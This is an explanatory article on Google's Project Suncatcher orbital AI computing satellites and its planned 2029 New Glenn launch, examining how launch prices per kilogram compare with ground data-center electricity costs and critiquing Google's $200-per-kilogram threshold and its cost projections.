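# Launch costs and Google's 2029 Suncatcher flight: can AI computing in orbit compete with data centers on the ground?

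## The 2029 launch booking and how launch prices are measured

Project Suncatcher is a Google research project that aims to run artificial intelligence on solar-powered satellites. The satellites would carry tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips Google designs for its own data centers. On 19 November 2026 Google booked the project's first large rocket. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, announced a launch services agreement with Google, under which the customer buys a ride to a chosen orbit and the launch company keeps and operates the rocket.

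Google plans to launch the satellites in the first quarter of 2029 on New Glenn, Blue Origin's heavy-lift rocket. Reuters' *Google picks Bezos' Blue Origin to launch AI computing satellites in 2029* (2026) reports that the rocket will carry several satellites, each with about the computing capacity of one data-center rack (a cabinet of servers). They will go to a sun-synchronous orbit, where sunlight can be nearly continuous. Google already has one small prototype in space, launched on a shared flight. The New Glenn mission will be the first heavy-lift launch reserved for Suncatcher alone. *We’re partnering with Blue Origin on our first heavy-lift Project Suncatcher launch* (Beals, 2026) calls the project a "long-term moonshot", Google's term for an ambitious research bet.

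Blue Origin disclosed neither the value of the deal nor the number of satellites, according to EconoTimes' *Google Selects Blue Origin for 2029 Orbital AI Satellite Launch* (2026). Without the price and the total mass, nobody outside the two companies can calculate what Google is paying per kilogram, so any such figure is an estimate. Google did have alternatives. Bisnow's *Google, SpaceX In Talks To Launch Orbital Data Centers* described reported talks with SpaceX and several other launch providers in May 2026. An explosion hit New Glenn's launchpad the same month.

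Several racks is very little computing by AI industry standards. Bisnow also reports a deal giving the AI company Anthropic 300 megawatts of computing at a SpaceX site in Memphis. Even if each Suncatcher satellite ran at 100 kilowatts, matching that one deal would take 3,000 of them. The 2029 flight is therefore an experiment, and it could succeed completely without showing that orbital computing is cheap.

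### Why put computers in orbit

Sunlight is the attraction of putting AI computing in orbit. A solar panel on the ground loses output to night, clouds, the atmosphere and the low angle of the Sun for much of the day. A panel in the right orbit can receive up to eight times as much solar energy in a year as one at mid-latitudes on Earth, according to *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025).

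Simple arithmetic supports the eightfold figure. Above the atmosphere, a square meter facing the Sun receives about 1.36 kilowatts, or roughly 11,900 kilowatt-hours over a year without darkness. An eighth of that is about 1,500 kilowatt-hours, a plausible yearly total for a square meter of ground in a temperate country. A very sunny desert site would receive more, which is why the claim is worded "up to".

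Engineers have wanted to use this energy for decades, but getting the power back to Earth has been a major obstacle. Google's proposal avoids the problem by putting the computers in orbit, so only data has to come down. Because the light is nearly constant, a satellite also needs fewer heavy batteries. A data center in orbit uses no land, cooling water or grid electricity.

The factor of eight describes energy per panel, though, and a buyer cares about cost per unit of energy. A developer on the ground can make up the difference with more panels and some batteries. An orbital operator also has to pay for a rocket, so whether the idea makes economic sense depends first on the launch price.

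### From design paper to heavy rocket

Google announced Suncatcher on 4 November 2025, together with the design paper by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. They propose many smaller satellites that fly close together and work as one machine, rather than one giant orbital data center that people or robots would have to assemble in space. Their example has 81 satellites within a circle of one-kilometer radius, at an altitude of 650 kilometers, with neighbors 100 to 200 meters apart.

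The satellites would fly close together because large AI models run on many chips that constantly exchange data. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that each link between satellites would have to carry on the order of 10 terabits per second. Commercial laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second, at least a hundred times less. The faster equipment used in ground data centers needs far more light at the receiver. Because a laser beam spreads as it travels, halving the distance quadruples the light that arrives, so satellites flying close together can use this equipment. Google's team sent 800 gigabits per second each way across a short gap on a laboratory bench, but nobody has yet shown this between two satellites flying in formation.

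Google planned a "learning mission" with Planet, which operates Earth-imaging satellites. Beals (2025) said in *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* that two prototypes would launch by early 2027 to test the chips in space and try sharing AI work over an optical link. Rojas (2026) reported in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* that one of them, carrying four TPUs, left Vandenberg Space Force Base in California on 1 October 2026 aboard a SpaceX Falcon 9 shared with other customers' satellites. Ruwitch and Brumfiel (2026) wrote in *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* that the satellite is about the size of a fridge. It returned its first AI response before the end of October, Beals (2026) announced in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*.

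The link test needs two satellites and is due in 2027. The New Glenn flight would follow about two years later. EconoTimes observed that Blue Origin's announcement does not explain how the 2029 mission relates to the two-prototype plan. The hardware would increase greatly, from four chips on a shared rocket to several racks on a rocket of their own.

### How launch prices are measured

People usually quote the price of launch in dollars per kilogram, but one flight can yield several different values, depending on which dollar amount is divided by which mass. Suppose that a flight costs the rocket's operator $40 million and sells for $60 million. The rocket can lift 20,000 kilograms to the easiest low orbit to reach, or 15,000 kilograms to a sun-synchronous orbit. A customer buys the whole flight and loads ten satellites of 1,000 kilograms each.

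The launch price is what the customer pays, here $60 million, and the launch cost is what the operator spends, here $40 million. Divided by 20,000 kilograms, the price is $3,000 per kilogram and the cost is $2,000. Writers on the subject often swap the two words, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use both for the same $200 figure. Their paper cites estimates that SpaceX's margins run as high as 75 percent, which would make its price four times its cost. They expect competition from companies such as Blue Origin to narrow that margin. Scarcity pushes margins up, because a launch company with a full order book can cut its costs without lowering its prices. Aviation Week's *Amazon Commits To 120 Additional New Glenn Launches* describes Amazon securing 120 further flights while the space industry struggles with rocket supply.

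**Orbit.** How much a rocket can carry depends on the orbit it is going to, so NASA specifies one in its minimum requirement for launch contractors. They must be able to lift at least 250 kilograms to a circular orbit 200 kilometers high, inclined 28.5 degrees to the equator. That inclination matches the latitude of Cape Canaveral, so a rocket launched there reaches it by flying due east, which lets Earth's rotation supply some of the speed.

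A sun-synchronous orbit is still a low orbit, but it is harder to reach. It passes close to the poles, so the rocket gets no help from Earth's rotation and has to work slightly against it. Earth's bulge at the equator turns the plane of the orbit once a year, which keeps the orbit at a steady angle to the Sun. The operator chooses this angle. A satellite that crosses the equator at noon and midnight spends about a third of each orbit in Earth's shadow. Google's design uses the dawn-dusk version, which follows the line between day and night and keeps the panels in sunlight almost all the time.

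Blue Origin says New Glenn can carry 45 metric tons to low Earth orbit and more than 13 to geostationary transfer orbit, the elongated orbit that many communications satellites use to reach their final high orbits. Its capacity to a dawn-dusk orbit should lie between those figures, so dividing a New Glenn price by 45 tons would understate the Suncatcher flight's price per kilogram. In the invented example, the change of orbit alone raises the price from $3,000 to $4,000 per kilogram.

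The lowest advertised prices per kilogram are usually the price of a whole rocket divided by the most it can carry. Few customers get that price. Satellites with large folded panels and radiators can fill the nose cone before they reach the weight limit, and the buyer of a dedicated flight also pays for the unused capacity. The ten satellites in the invented example weigh 10,000 kilograms in total, so their owner actually pays $6,000 per kilogram.

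A small customer can instead buy space by the kilogram on a shared flight, or rideshare. The price has to cover unsold space and the work of fitting many satellites together, so the company selling the space might charge $7,500 per kilogram on the same invented rocket. The owner of a single 200-kilogram satellite would happily pay $1.5 million rather than $60 million for the whole rocket. Rideshare prices are a fair guide to the cost of launching a prototype, but a poor one for a fleet.

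Data center operators need power for their computers, so to be useful to them, a launch price per kilogram has to be converted to a price per kilowatt. The conversion uses the satellite's mass per kilowatt, which is the number of kilograms launched for each kilowatt of power it has. If the panels on each hypothetical 1,000-kilogram satellite produce 40 kilowatts, the mass per kilowatt is 25 kilograms.

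The launch then has to be spread over time, because the satellite works for years and a ground data center pays for electricity as it goes. The common unit is the kilowatt-year: one kilowatt running without a break for a year, or 8,760 kilowatt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a kilowatt-year of electricity costs $876. Google's equivalent for orbit, the launched power price, is the launch bill for a satellite divided by its power and by its working life:

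launched power price = price per kilogram × mass per kilowatt ÷ years of working life

With a life of five years, the invented flight gives these results:

| Basis of the calculation | Dollars per kilogram | Dollars per kilowatt per year |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's cost, full load to the easiest low orbit | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Customer's price, full load to the easiest low orbit | 3,000 | 15,000 |
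| Customer's price, full load to sun-synchronous orbit | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Customer's price, satellites actually on board | 6,000 | 30,000 |

Only the last row shows what the customer pays. The first row shows a cost rather than a price, and mistaking it for the customer's bill would understate the bill by a factor of three.

In the formula, the launched power price also depends on the satellite. Halving the satellite's mass per kilowatt reduces it as much as halving the launch price, while a satellite that fails after two and a half years has twice the launched power price of one that lasts five. Google's measure counts the solar panels' output, but some of that power runs pumps and radios or is lost on the way to the chips. If 30 of the 40 kilowatts reach the computers, the $30,000 in the last row becomes $40,000 per kilowatt of computing power.

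Dividing the launch cost by the satellite's years of life also leaves out interest. A satellite operator pays for the launch before the satellite does any work, whereas a ground operator pays for electricity month by month. With interest at 8 percent, the $30,000 rises to about $37,600. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues do not include interest in their comparison, which makes orbit look somewhat cheaper.

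A larger omission is that the launched power price excludes the costs of building, running and replacing the satellite, including its chips. A cheap satellite and an expensive one therefore have the same launched power price if their mass, power and lifetime match. The best-known number in the debate, Google's threshold of $200 per kilogram, has the same limitation, because it is the launch price at which the launched power price would roughly equal a ground data center's electricity bill. The launch price at which orbital computing as a whole would cost the same as computing on the ground is a separate number, called the full-cost break-even price, and calculating it requires a price for the satellites as well as for the rocket.

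## Google's comparison of launch cost with ground electricity bills

No rack-scale AI satellite existed when Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compared the cost of launch with the cost of electricity, so they used communications satellites as stand-ins. For each one, they calculated the launched power price, which is the launch cost (price per kilogram times mass) divided by the product of the satellite's solar power and its lifespan in years.

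Their main example is the V2 Mini, a satellite in SpaceX's Starlink internet network. They chose the lighter "optimized" version that SpaceX introduced in 2024. Starlink's *Progress 2024* (2024) gives its mass as about 575 kilograms but does not give its power, so Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimated the power from the size of the solar panels. They took a panel area of about 105 square meters and sunlight of 1.361 kilowatts per square meter. They assumed that solar cells cover 90 percent of the panels and turn 22 percent of the light into electricity:

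105 × 1.361 × 0.90 × 0.22 = 28.3 kilowatts

That makes about 20 kilograms of satellite for each kilowatt of panel output. At $3,600 per kilogram, Google's figure for a Falcon 9 with a reusable booster, launching one satellite costs $2.07 million. Dividing that by 28.3 kilowatts and a five-year life matches Google's $14,700 per kilowatt per year, allowing for rounding. At $200 per kilogram, the same launch costs $115,000, and the launched power price falls to about $810.

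Google's team did the same for three other satellites: the first Starlink model, one from OneWeb (another internet network) and one from Iridium (a satellite phone network).

| Satellite | Mass (kg) | Power (kW) | Mass per kilowatt of panel output (kg) | Life (years) | $/kW/year at $3,600/kg | $/kW/year at $200/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink V2 Mini, optimized | 575 | 28 (estimate) | 20 | 5 | 14,700 | 810 |
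| Starlink v1 | 260 | 7 (estimate) | 37 | 5 | 26,600 | 1,470 |
| OneWeb | 150 | 0.8 | 188 | 5 | 135,800 | 7,500 |
| Iridium | 860 | 2 | 430 | 12.5 | 124,600 | 6,900 |

The results at $200 per kilogram differ by a factor of nine, mostly because the satellites differ in mass per kilowatt. Iridium's satellites have the most mass per kilowatt, but they also last the longest. If they lasted five years, their launched power price would be $17,200 rather than $6,900.

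Agüera y Arcas and colleagues attribute the spread at least partly to the satellites' different purposes. A phone network operator needs antennas and reliability, and has little reason to carry more solar panels than its radios can use. An AI satellite would use its solar power mainly for computing, so its designers would put much more emphasis on generating it. The V2 Mini is therefore the most relevant of the four, and the $7,500 at the top of the range is a poor guide to Suncatcher.

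The $810 figure has its own flaw, because it seems to combine the panel area of one version of the satellite with the mass of another. The panel area comes from *Starlink Generation 2 Mini Satellites* (Mallama, Cole and colleagues, 2023), a study of how bright the original V2 Mini looks from the ground. SpaceX later made the satellite lighter. Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX unveils first batch of larger upgraded Starlink satellites* gives the original's mass as about 800 kilograms. Starlink describes the optimized version as nearly 22 percent lighter than the original, which would put the original nearer 740 kilograms. Starlink also mentions an upgraded power system in the optimized version but doesn't give a new panel area.

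Google's figure of $810 per kilowatt per year holds if the panels stayed the same size, but it could be too high or too low if their size changed. Using the original version for both mass and area gives $1,040 to $1,130, so Google's figure could be off by a quarter or more, even without counting any computing hardware.

### The electricity bill on the ground

A data center on the ground buys more electricity than its computers use, because cooling and power conversion use some too. The industry measures this with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the electricity entering the facility divided by the electricity reaching the computers. At a PUE of 1.4, the operator pays for 1.4 kilowatts for every kilowatt the computers use.

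Google's team took electricity prices of $0.06 to $0.25 per kilowatt-hour and PUEs of 1.09 to 1.4. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, the two ends of the range are:

8,760 × $0.06 × 1.09 = $573

8,760 × $0.25 × 1.4 = $3,066

Google rounds these to $570 and $3,000 per kilowatt per year. The V2 Mini's $810 falls inside that range, so Google concludes that launch at $200 per kilogram would cost roughly as much as electricity on the ground.

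The range is wide, though, and its upper end is unusual. Google's prices come from Nlyte's *Data Center Rack Power Costs*, a blog post by a company that sells data center management software. The post uses industrial electricity rates from March 2025, which ranged from 6.15 cents per kilowatt-hour in Iowa to 24.96 cents in Rhode Island and averaged 10.63 cents. A company choosing a site for a large AI data center would normally avoid the most expensive states. In 2024, industrial customers paid an average of 7.21 cents in Georgia, 8.50 in Florida and 21.53 in California, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Electric Power Annual* (2025).

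EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) gives more recent national averages of 9.64 cents per kilowatt-hour for industrial customers and 14.47 cents for commercial customers in August 2026. At Google's own PUE, which Nlyte puts at around 1.10, those prices come to about $930 and $1,390 per kilowatt per year. Google's $810 is a little below the industrial figure and well below the commercial one, so on Google's own terms the comparison looks reasonable for a typical American site.

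Rising electricity prices on the ground also favor orbit. The average industrial price rose 7.3 percent in the year to August 2026, and every increase raises the launch price at which launch costs would equal electricity bills on the ground.

### Where the $200 comes from

Because ground electricity prices vary so much, there is no single break-even launch price. For the V2 Mini, launch cost would equal the cost of the cheapest ground electricity in Google's range at about $140 per kilogram, the $930 bill at about $230, and the most expensive electricity at about $740.

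Agüera y Arcas and colleagues based the $200 per kilogram figure on earlier work on satellites that would collect solar energy and beam it down to Earth, rather than calculating the launch price that would match ground electricity bills. According to economic studies, those satellites might become viable at $500 per kilogram to geostationary transfer orbit. SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket can carry only about 40 percent as much to that orbit as to low Earth orbit, so $500 per kilogram there corresponds to about $200 in low orbit. Google's team adds that SpaceX and others often cite $200 as the price below which launch might stop being the limiting cost of ambitious space projects.

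Google then calculated what launch costs of $200 and $300 per kilogram would mean for a data center. At $300, the launched power price is about $1,200 per kilowatt per year, still within the range of ground electricity costs. The $200 threshold is therefore a round number within a broad range, and missing it by $50 would not change the conclusion. Google projects that launch costs will reach $200 around the mid-2030s.

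### Google's reasons for leaving out chips and buildings

Google's team describes the comparison as a check on launch costs, not "a full economic analysis". They write that a strict like-for-like comparison would need more precise costs for the satellite design. They leave out chips because both kinds of data center need them, and buildings and other infrastructure because these are separate from power.

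The argument about chips holds for the purchase price, because a TPU costs Google the same in orbit as on the ground, and adding an equal sum to both sides would not change the difference between them. But the argument also requires the chips to do the same amount of work over their lives. When a chip fails on the ground, a technician replaces it, and the power and cooling equipment around it stays in use. In orbit, the failed chip is not replaced, and the panels and radiators that served it go unused.

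*Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates the losses from hardware failure. It assumes that an orbital data center loses 9 percent of its computing capacity each year, which would leave about 62 percent after five years. To make up the loss, the operator would have to buy roughly 40 percent more launch and supporting hardware. Nobody has yet run enough AI chips in orbit to know whether the true failure rate is higher or lower.

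Google's reason for leaving out infrastructure is weaker. On the ground, a data center's owner pays separately for the building and for electricity. The utility recovers the cost of its power stations and transmission lines through the electricity price. In orbit, the satellite's owner has to buy the solar panels that generate the power. The launched power price includes the cost of launching those panels but not of buying them, while the ground electricity price covers the whole cost of generating and delivering power.

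Leaving out infrastructure also makes ground data centers look cheaper, because they need buildings, cooling equipment and backup power. A satellite's structure and radiators do some of the same jobs. Google's comparison doesn't give the cost of either kind of infrastructure, so it doesn't show which side benefits more from the omission.

### Testing the omissions

The easiest omission to check is that the orbital figure makes no allowance for the satellite's own overheads. The ground figure is per kilowatt reaching the computers, because Google included the PUE.

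In *Orbital Data Centers* (2026), Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, estimates how large those overheads might be for a satellite that delivers one megawatt to its computers. In the main case, pumps, radios, steering and other equipment add 25 percent to the power needed. Conversion and distribution lose 8 percent of the panels' output, and the panels themselves produce 15 percent less by the end of the satellite's life than when new. Together with a small allowance for time in shadow, these overheads mean the satellite needs panels that produce 1.69 kilowatts when new for every kilowatt of computing.

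On those assumptions, the V2 Mini's 28.3 kilowatts of panels would run about 17 kilowatts of computers. At a launch price of $200 per kilogram, the launched power price would rise from $810 to about $1,370 per kilowatt of computing. The launch price would have to fall to about $118 per kilogram to bring that figure back to $810. A modeler chose these inputs and a good design might do better, but no satellite can deliver all of its panels' output to its chips.

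An AI satellite would also carry different equipment. A V2 Mini's 575 kilograms include antennas that Suncatcher would not need and some means of getting rid of heat, but no racks of AI chips or radiators sized for them. Turyshev estimates 34 to 59 kilograms for each kilowatt delivered to the computers, of which radiators account for 12.5 in the main case. At $200 per kilogram, launching that mass would cost $1,360 to $2,360 per kilowatt per year over five years. This range includes the extra panels, so it replaces the $1,370 above rather than adding to it.

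*The $200/kg Threshold* (2026), a separate estimate, gives an even wider range. It adds up the parts of a 100-megawatt orbital data center, including its computers and spares, in light, middle and heavy versions. At $200 per kilogram, their launched power prices are $851, $1,656 and $3,105 per kilowatt of computing. The light version is close to Google's $810, so Google's figure is achievable in theory. Reaching it would take unusually light solar panels and radiators running at 127°C, and no one has yet combined the necessary temperature, weight and reliability at anything like this scale.

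The cost of building the satellite affects the comparison more. *The $200/kg Threshold* allows $8 million per megawatt for everything except the computers: panels, batteries, cooling, structure, shielding, communications and propulsion. Spread over five years, that is $1,600 per kilowatt per year, or about twice Google's launched power price. The $8 million figure is a guess, because the industry has never built such a system. Even at half that amount, this hardware would cost about as much each year as Google's estimate for launching the satellite.

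Failures raise the cost further. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call redundant provisioning (installing spare chips from the start) the simplest answer to failures in orbit, but their calculation uses an ordinary Starlink satellite that works for its full five years. Under Turyshev's correction for failures, if an operator loses 10 percent of its satellites a year and does not replace them, each unit of computing it delivers over five years costs 27 percent more. If it loses 20 percent a year, each unit costs 58 percent more.

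At a launch price of $200 per kilogram, applying the smaller increase to Turyshev's mass range gives a launched power price of roughly $1,700 to $3,000. That is within Google's range for ground electricity, but two to three times the $930 that an average industrial customer with Google's PUE would pay. It also excludes the cost of building the satellites.

Google's $200 is also a price to low Earth orbit in general, not to Suncatcher's dawn-dusk orbit. If a rocket can carry a quarter less to that orbit, as in the previous section's invented example, a price of $200 per kilogram to the easiest orbit becomes $267 to Suncatcher's. That alone would raise the $810 to $1,080. Interest at 8 percent would add another quarter. Google's formula also leaves out the cost of running the fleet, including flight control and the stations that exchange data with the ground.

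### How the threshold became a break-even price

Most of these limits are clear in Google's paper but less clear in the blog post that announced it. The paper compares the cost of launch with ground energy costs. In the post, Beals replaces the cost of launch with the cost of "launching and operating" a space-based data center, although the calculation includes no operating costs. Universe Today's *Google's Plan for Space-Based Computing* repeated the blog's wording.

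Two other outlets turned Google's comparison of launch and electricity costs into a comparison of whole data centers. Semafor wrote in *Google wants to build solar powered data centers in space* that a price of $200 per kilogram would put an orbital data center "on par with a terrestrial one" per kilowatt. TechRepublic wrote in *Google’s ‘Project Suncatcher’ Aims to Power AI Data Centers from Space* that an orbital data center might eventually cost no more to run than one on the ground. Scientific American was closer to the paper when it reported that launch prices would have to fall below $200 per kilogram for Google's vision "to make sense", since cheap launch can be necessary without being enough.

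Analysts who have built their own models tend to distinguish the two prices. *The $200/kg Threshold* argues that Google's number does not prove that orbital data centers beat those on the ground. In its middle design, launch costs as much as the spacecraft, excluding computers, at a launch price of $193 per kilogram. Around that price, launch stops being the overriding expense, and the cost of the satellites starts to determine whether orbit can compete. Forethought estimates that solar power in orbit would match the cost of off-grid solar power on the ground at a launch price of about $250 per kilogram, but that orbital data centers as a whole would need a price of about $100.

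## Google's projections of when launch could reach $200 per kilogram

Google expects launch prices to fall to $200 per kilogram around the mid-2030s. At that price, launch would cost about as much as ground electricity. Google's team supports the projection by extending the past fall in SpaceX's prices into the future and, separately, by adding up what it might cost SpaceX to fly Starship, the very large reusable rocket the company is developing. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues kept the mid-2030s date when they revised their paper in June 2026.

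### Extending the fall in SpaceX's prices

Many products get cheaper by a roughly constant percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. Theodore Wright described the pattern in 1936, in a paper on the cost of airplanes. The percentage is called the learning rate. At a learning rate of 20 percent, a price of $1,000 falls to $800 after one doubling and $640 after two:

price = starting price × (1 − learning rate)^(number of doublings)

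Google's team calculates a learning rate of about 20 percent for launch, based on SpaceX's prices and the total mass it has put into orbit on all its rockets. They put the price of Falcon 1, SpaceX's first rocket, at $30,000 per kilogram or more, adjusted for inflation. By the time the much larger Falcon Heavy arrived, SpaceX had launched about 400 tonnes and the lowest price had dropped to about $1,800 per kilogram.

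To get from $1,800 to $200 per kilogram, the price must fall by a factor of nine. If it drops 20 percent each time the total mass launched doubles, that takes about 9.8 doublings, from 400 tonnes to roughly 370,000. If each Starship carries 200 tonnes, SpaceX would need about 1,800 flights, or 180 a year for ten years.

The number of flights in Google's projection is less surprising than the mass. *From Sputnik to Starship* (Terzi and Nicoli, 2026), an economic study of launch costs, counts more than 165 flights of SpaceX's Falcon 9 in 2025, but a Falcon 9 carries far less than Google's projection assumes per flight. SpaceX had launched about 7,400 tonnes in total by 31 March 2026, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its stock market listing. Google's projection requires fifty times that mass.

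Annual flights would have to start below the average of 180 and rise steeply, because Starship had made only test flights by September 2026. If it makes ten commercial flights in 2027 and the number then grows by the same percentage every year, SpaceX would have to increase the rate by about 72 percent a year to complete 1,800 flights by the end of 2035. It would fly some 760 times in the final year, or about twice a day. SpaceX says it wants to fly several times a day, so this is within its ambitions, though far beyond anything a rocket company has done.

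Google's team also gives a less demanding case, in which SpaceX launches 104,000 tonnes, 72 percent less than in the $200 case. The same curve then leads to a price of about $300 per kilogram. Launching that mass would take about 50 Starship flights a year.

### How much the answer depends on the inputs

Small changes in the learning rate make a large difference over so many doublings. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues warn that their estimate is highly sensitive to the source of the price data and the starting point, and report that different choices give rates of about 18 to 24 percent. Reaching $200 would take about 860,000 tonnes at 18 percent, which would require 430 Starship flights a year, and about 103,000 tonnes at 24 percent, which would require about 50.

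| Starting point | Learning rate | Target price per kilogram | Total mass needed (tonnes) | Flights a year for ten years, at 200 tonnes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,800 at 400 tonnes | 20% | $200 | 370,000 | 180 |
| $1,800 at 400 tonnes | 20% | $300 | 104,000 | 50 |
| $1,800 at 400 tonnes | 18% | $200 | 860,000 | 430 |
| $1,800 at 400 tonnes | 24% | $200 | 103,000 | 50 |
| $1,800 at 400 tonnes | 20% | $100 | 3.2 million | 1,600 |
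| $1,520 at 7,400 tonnes | 20% | $200 | 4.0 million | 2,000 |
| $1,520 at 7,400 tonnes | 24% | $200 | 1.2 million | 620 |

The $100 row matters because Forethought estimated the full-cost break-even price at about $100 per kilogram. If the price falls 20 percent each time the cumulative mass launched doubles, halving the price requires 8.6 times as much cumulative mass. A projection that makes $200 plausible for 2035 therefore gives little reason to expect $100 soon afterwards.

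Using a more recent starting point, as the last two rows do, changes the answer more than changing the learning rate does. Google starts its curve at Falcon Heavy's introduction in 2018, but SpaceX has launched about 7,000 tonnes since then. The total mass launched has therefore doubled more than four times, and a 20 percent drop with each doubling would have brought the lowest price down to about $700 per kilogram. *The $200/kg Threshold* divides Falcon Heavy's current list price of $97 million by its maximum load of 63,800 kilograms and gets $1,520 per kilogram. The lowest list price has therefore fallen by only about 15 percent since 2018, or 4 percent per doubling. If the 20 percent rate resumed from today's price and total mass, SpaceX would have to launch about 4 million tonnes to reach $200.

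Google could reasonably answer that launch prices have never fallen smoothly. Its chart shows large drops when Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy appeared, and a new rocket could produce another. If Starship enters service when SpaceX has launched a total of around 10,000 tonnes, its launches would have to sell for about $640 per kilogram to return to Google's curve. The first published Starship prices will be a good early test of the projection.

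Another weakness of starting from Falcon Heavy is that it rarely flies, accounting for just 11 of SpaceX's roughly 650 orbital launches by March 2026. Google's curve pairs Falcon Heavy's list price with the total mass carried by all of SpaceX's rockets. Most of that mass flew on Falcon 9, for which Google gives a price of $3,600 per kilogram. A curve based on the lowest price available can show what might be possible, but it doesn't track what customers have typically paid.

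### Evidence from 4,405 launches

Terzi and Nicoli tested the same pattern on a much larger dataset of 4,405 launches between 1960 and 2025, by more than 330 rocket configurations. They found that the average cost of putting a kilogram into low orbit fell from $87,023 to $3,868, in 2024 dollars, and that each doubling of the total payload launched cut the cost by 21.2 percent.

This supports Google's 20 percent less strongly than it appears to, because the two studies measure different things. Google uses SpaceX's lowest prices. Terzi and Nicoli use the average cost of building and preparing rockets worldwide, excluding development, and they count how much each rocket could carry rather than its actual cargo. The world has also launched much more than SpaceX has, so each doubling of the world's total takes more mass. If the cost started at $3,868 per kilogram and fell 21.2 percent with each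 doubling, it would take more than 12 doublings to reach $200, which means multiplying the total mass launched since 1960 by about 5,500.

Terzi and Nicoli nevertheless forecast average costs of $1,600 per kilogram by 2030 and about $300 by 2040. University of Cambridge's *space cargo costs set to plummet* (2026) gives the unrounded 2040 figure as $273. They reach these figures by using the faster rate they measured after 2010, when Falcon 9 first flew, instead of the 21.2 percent. They also found that costs fell 17 percent per doubling during the Cold War and 44 percent afterwards, so forecasters could justify very different dates for $200 depending on which rate they chose.

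Terzi and Nicoli's central forecast has costs falling somewhat more slowly than Google's does, with the average still above $200 per kilogram in 2040. Both projections could be right, because the cheapest rocket would reach $200 before the average one. Terzi and Nicoli consider their forecasts conservative. When they used data up to 2015 to predict the following decade, their method tended to underestimate how far costs would fall.

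They also separated the savings from making the same kind of rocket repeatedly from the savings from switching to cheaper rockets. Within a family of rockets, costs fell by only about 6 percent per doubling, or 8 percent since the end of the Cold War. Over the last three decades, moving payloads to cheaper rockets has reduced the average cost more than improvements within each family.

This is a problem for Google's curve, because almost all of the 370,000 tonnes would fly on Starship. The number of flights doubles about 10.8 times between the first commercial flight and the 1,800th. If each doubling cut Starship's price by 8 percent, the total reduction would be about 59 percent, so the price would have to start near $490 per kilogram to reach $200. Terzi and Nicoli cite an estimate of about $1,000 for Starship's initial cost, even with full reuse. From there, 1,800 flights at the same rate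 of reduction would lead to roughly $400.

Past rocket families may be a poor guide, though. Most of their rockets flew only once, so their makers could save money only by building them more cheaply. SpaceX can also save by flying each Starship more times, which is how Google's second method gets to much lower numbers.

### Adding up the cost of a Starship flight

For the second estimate, Google's team worked out what each Starship flight would cost SpaceX, using the published size, payload and number of engines planned for Starship 4, a future version. They estimate that launch would cost about $460 per kilogram if SpaceX threw the whole rocket away after one flight. At 200 tonnes per flight, that comes to $92 million. The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship* gives a similar figure of about $90 million for building a Starship.

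Reuse spreads the cost of the vehicle over several flights. Google puts fuel at about $8 per kilogram of payload, which leaves about $450 for the vehicle. Over ten flights, the vehicle's share falls to $45. Fuel brings the total to $53, and Google estimates $60 or less with refurbishment and occasional failures included. Over 100 flights, the vehicle's share falls to $4.50, and Google estimates a total of $15 or less.

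Flying each vehicle ten times would cut the original cost per kilogram by about 87 percent, while the next 90 flights would save only another $45 per kilogram. SpaceX could therefore fall far short of its goal of 100 flights per vehicle and still achieve most of the savings. It has to buy fuel for every flight, so the cost can't fall below $8 per kilogram.

These figures are costs to SpaceX. Google's team uses 75 percent as its upper estimate of the company's margin. At that margin, a cost of $60 per kilogram means a customer price of $240, which the team reports as less than $250. This is $40 above the $200 threshold, but at a 70 percent margin the price would be exactly $200.

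| Flights per vehicle | Google's estimate of SpaceX's cost per kilogram | Customer's price at a 75% margin | Same price if the rocket carries 100 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no reuse) | $460 | $1,840 | $3,680 |
| 10 | $60 | $240 | $480 |
| 100, with costlier refurbishment | $38 | $152 | $304 |
| 100 | $15 | $60 | $120 |

If a flight costs the same but carries half as much, every price per kilogram doubles, as the last column shows. The 200-tonne payload is a design target for a rocket that has not flown. SpaceX is designing the current version, Starship V3, to carry 100 tonnes when fully reusable, and says later generations should double that.

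The numbers of flights per vehicle are targets too. SpaceX has flown a single Falcon 9 booster 34 times, so ten flights for Starship's booster would not be surprising. The upper stage is harder to reuse because it has to survive the return from orbital speed. SpaceX does not recover Falcon 9's upper stage, and by September 2026 it had not shown that it could routinely recover and reuse both stages of Starship.

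Google also takes its refurbishment and failure rates from Falcon 9. Its main case assumes that refurbishing a Starship costs about 1 percent of the vehicle's cost. Raising this to 15 percent increases the cost after 100 reuses from $15 to $38 per kilogram. That increase seems too small, because 15 percent of a vehicle costing $450 per kilogram would be $68. Google must be applying the percentage to only part of the vehicle, but the paper doesn't explain which part. Counting the full 15 percent would bring the total to about $80 per kilogram and the customer's price, at a 75 percent margin, to about $320.

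Tim Farrar, a satellite market analyst quoted in *Starship’s path to reusability looks murky after SpaceX’s S-1* (2026), estimates that without full reuse a Starship launch could cost as much as $100 million, or $1,000 per kilogram with a 100-tonne payload. SpaceX would also have to build a new upper stage for every flight, which would limit how often it could launch. Partial reuse would therefore undermine both of Google's methods, including the learning curve, which depends on frequent flights.

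SpaceX's own goals are broadly consistent with Google's estimates. In its filing, SpaceX says it aims to cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99 percent from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram, to $185 or less. The Next Web reports a more ambitious target of $10 to $100 per kilogram. These figures are also costs rather than prices, and at a 75 percent margin, a cost of $185 would become a price of $740.

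### Why lower costs might not mean lower prices

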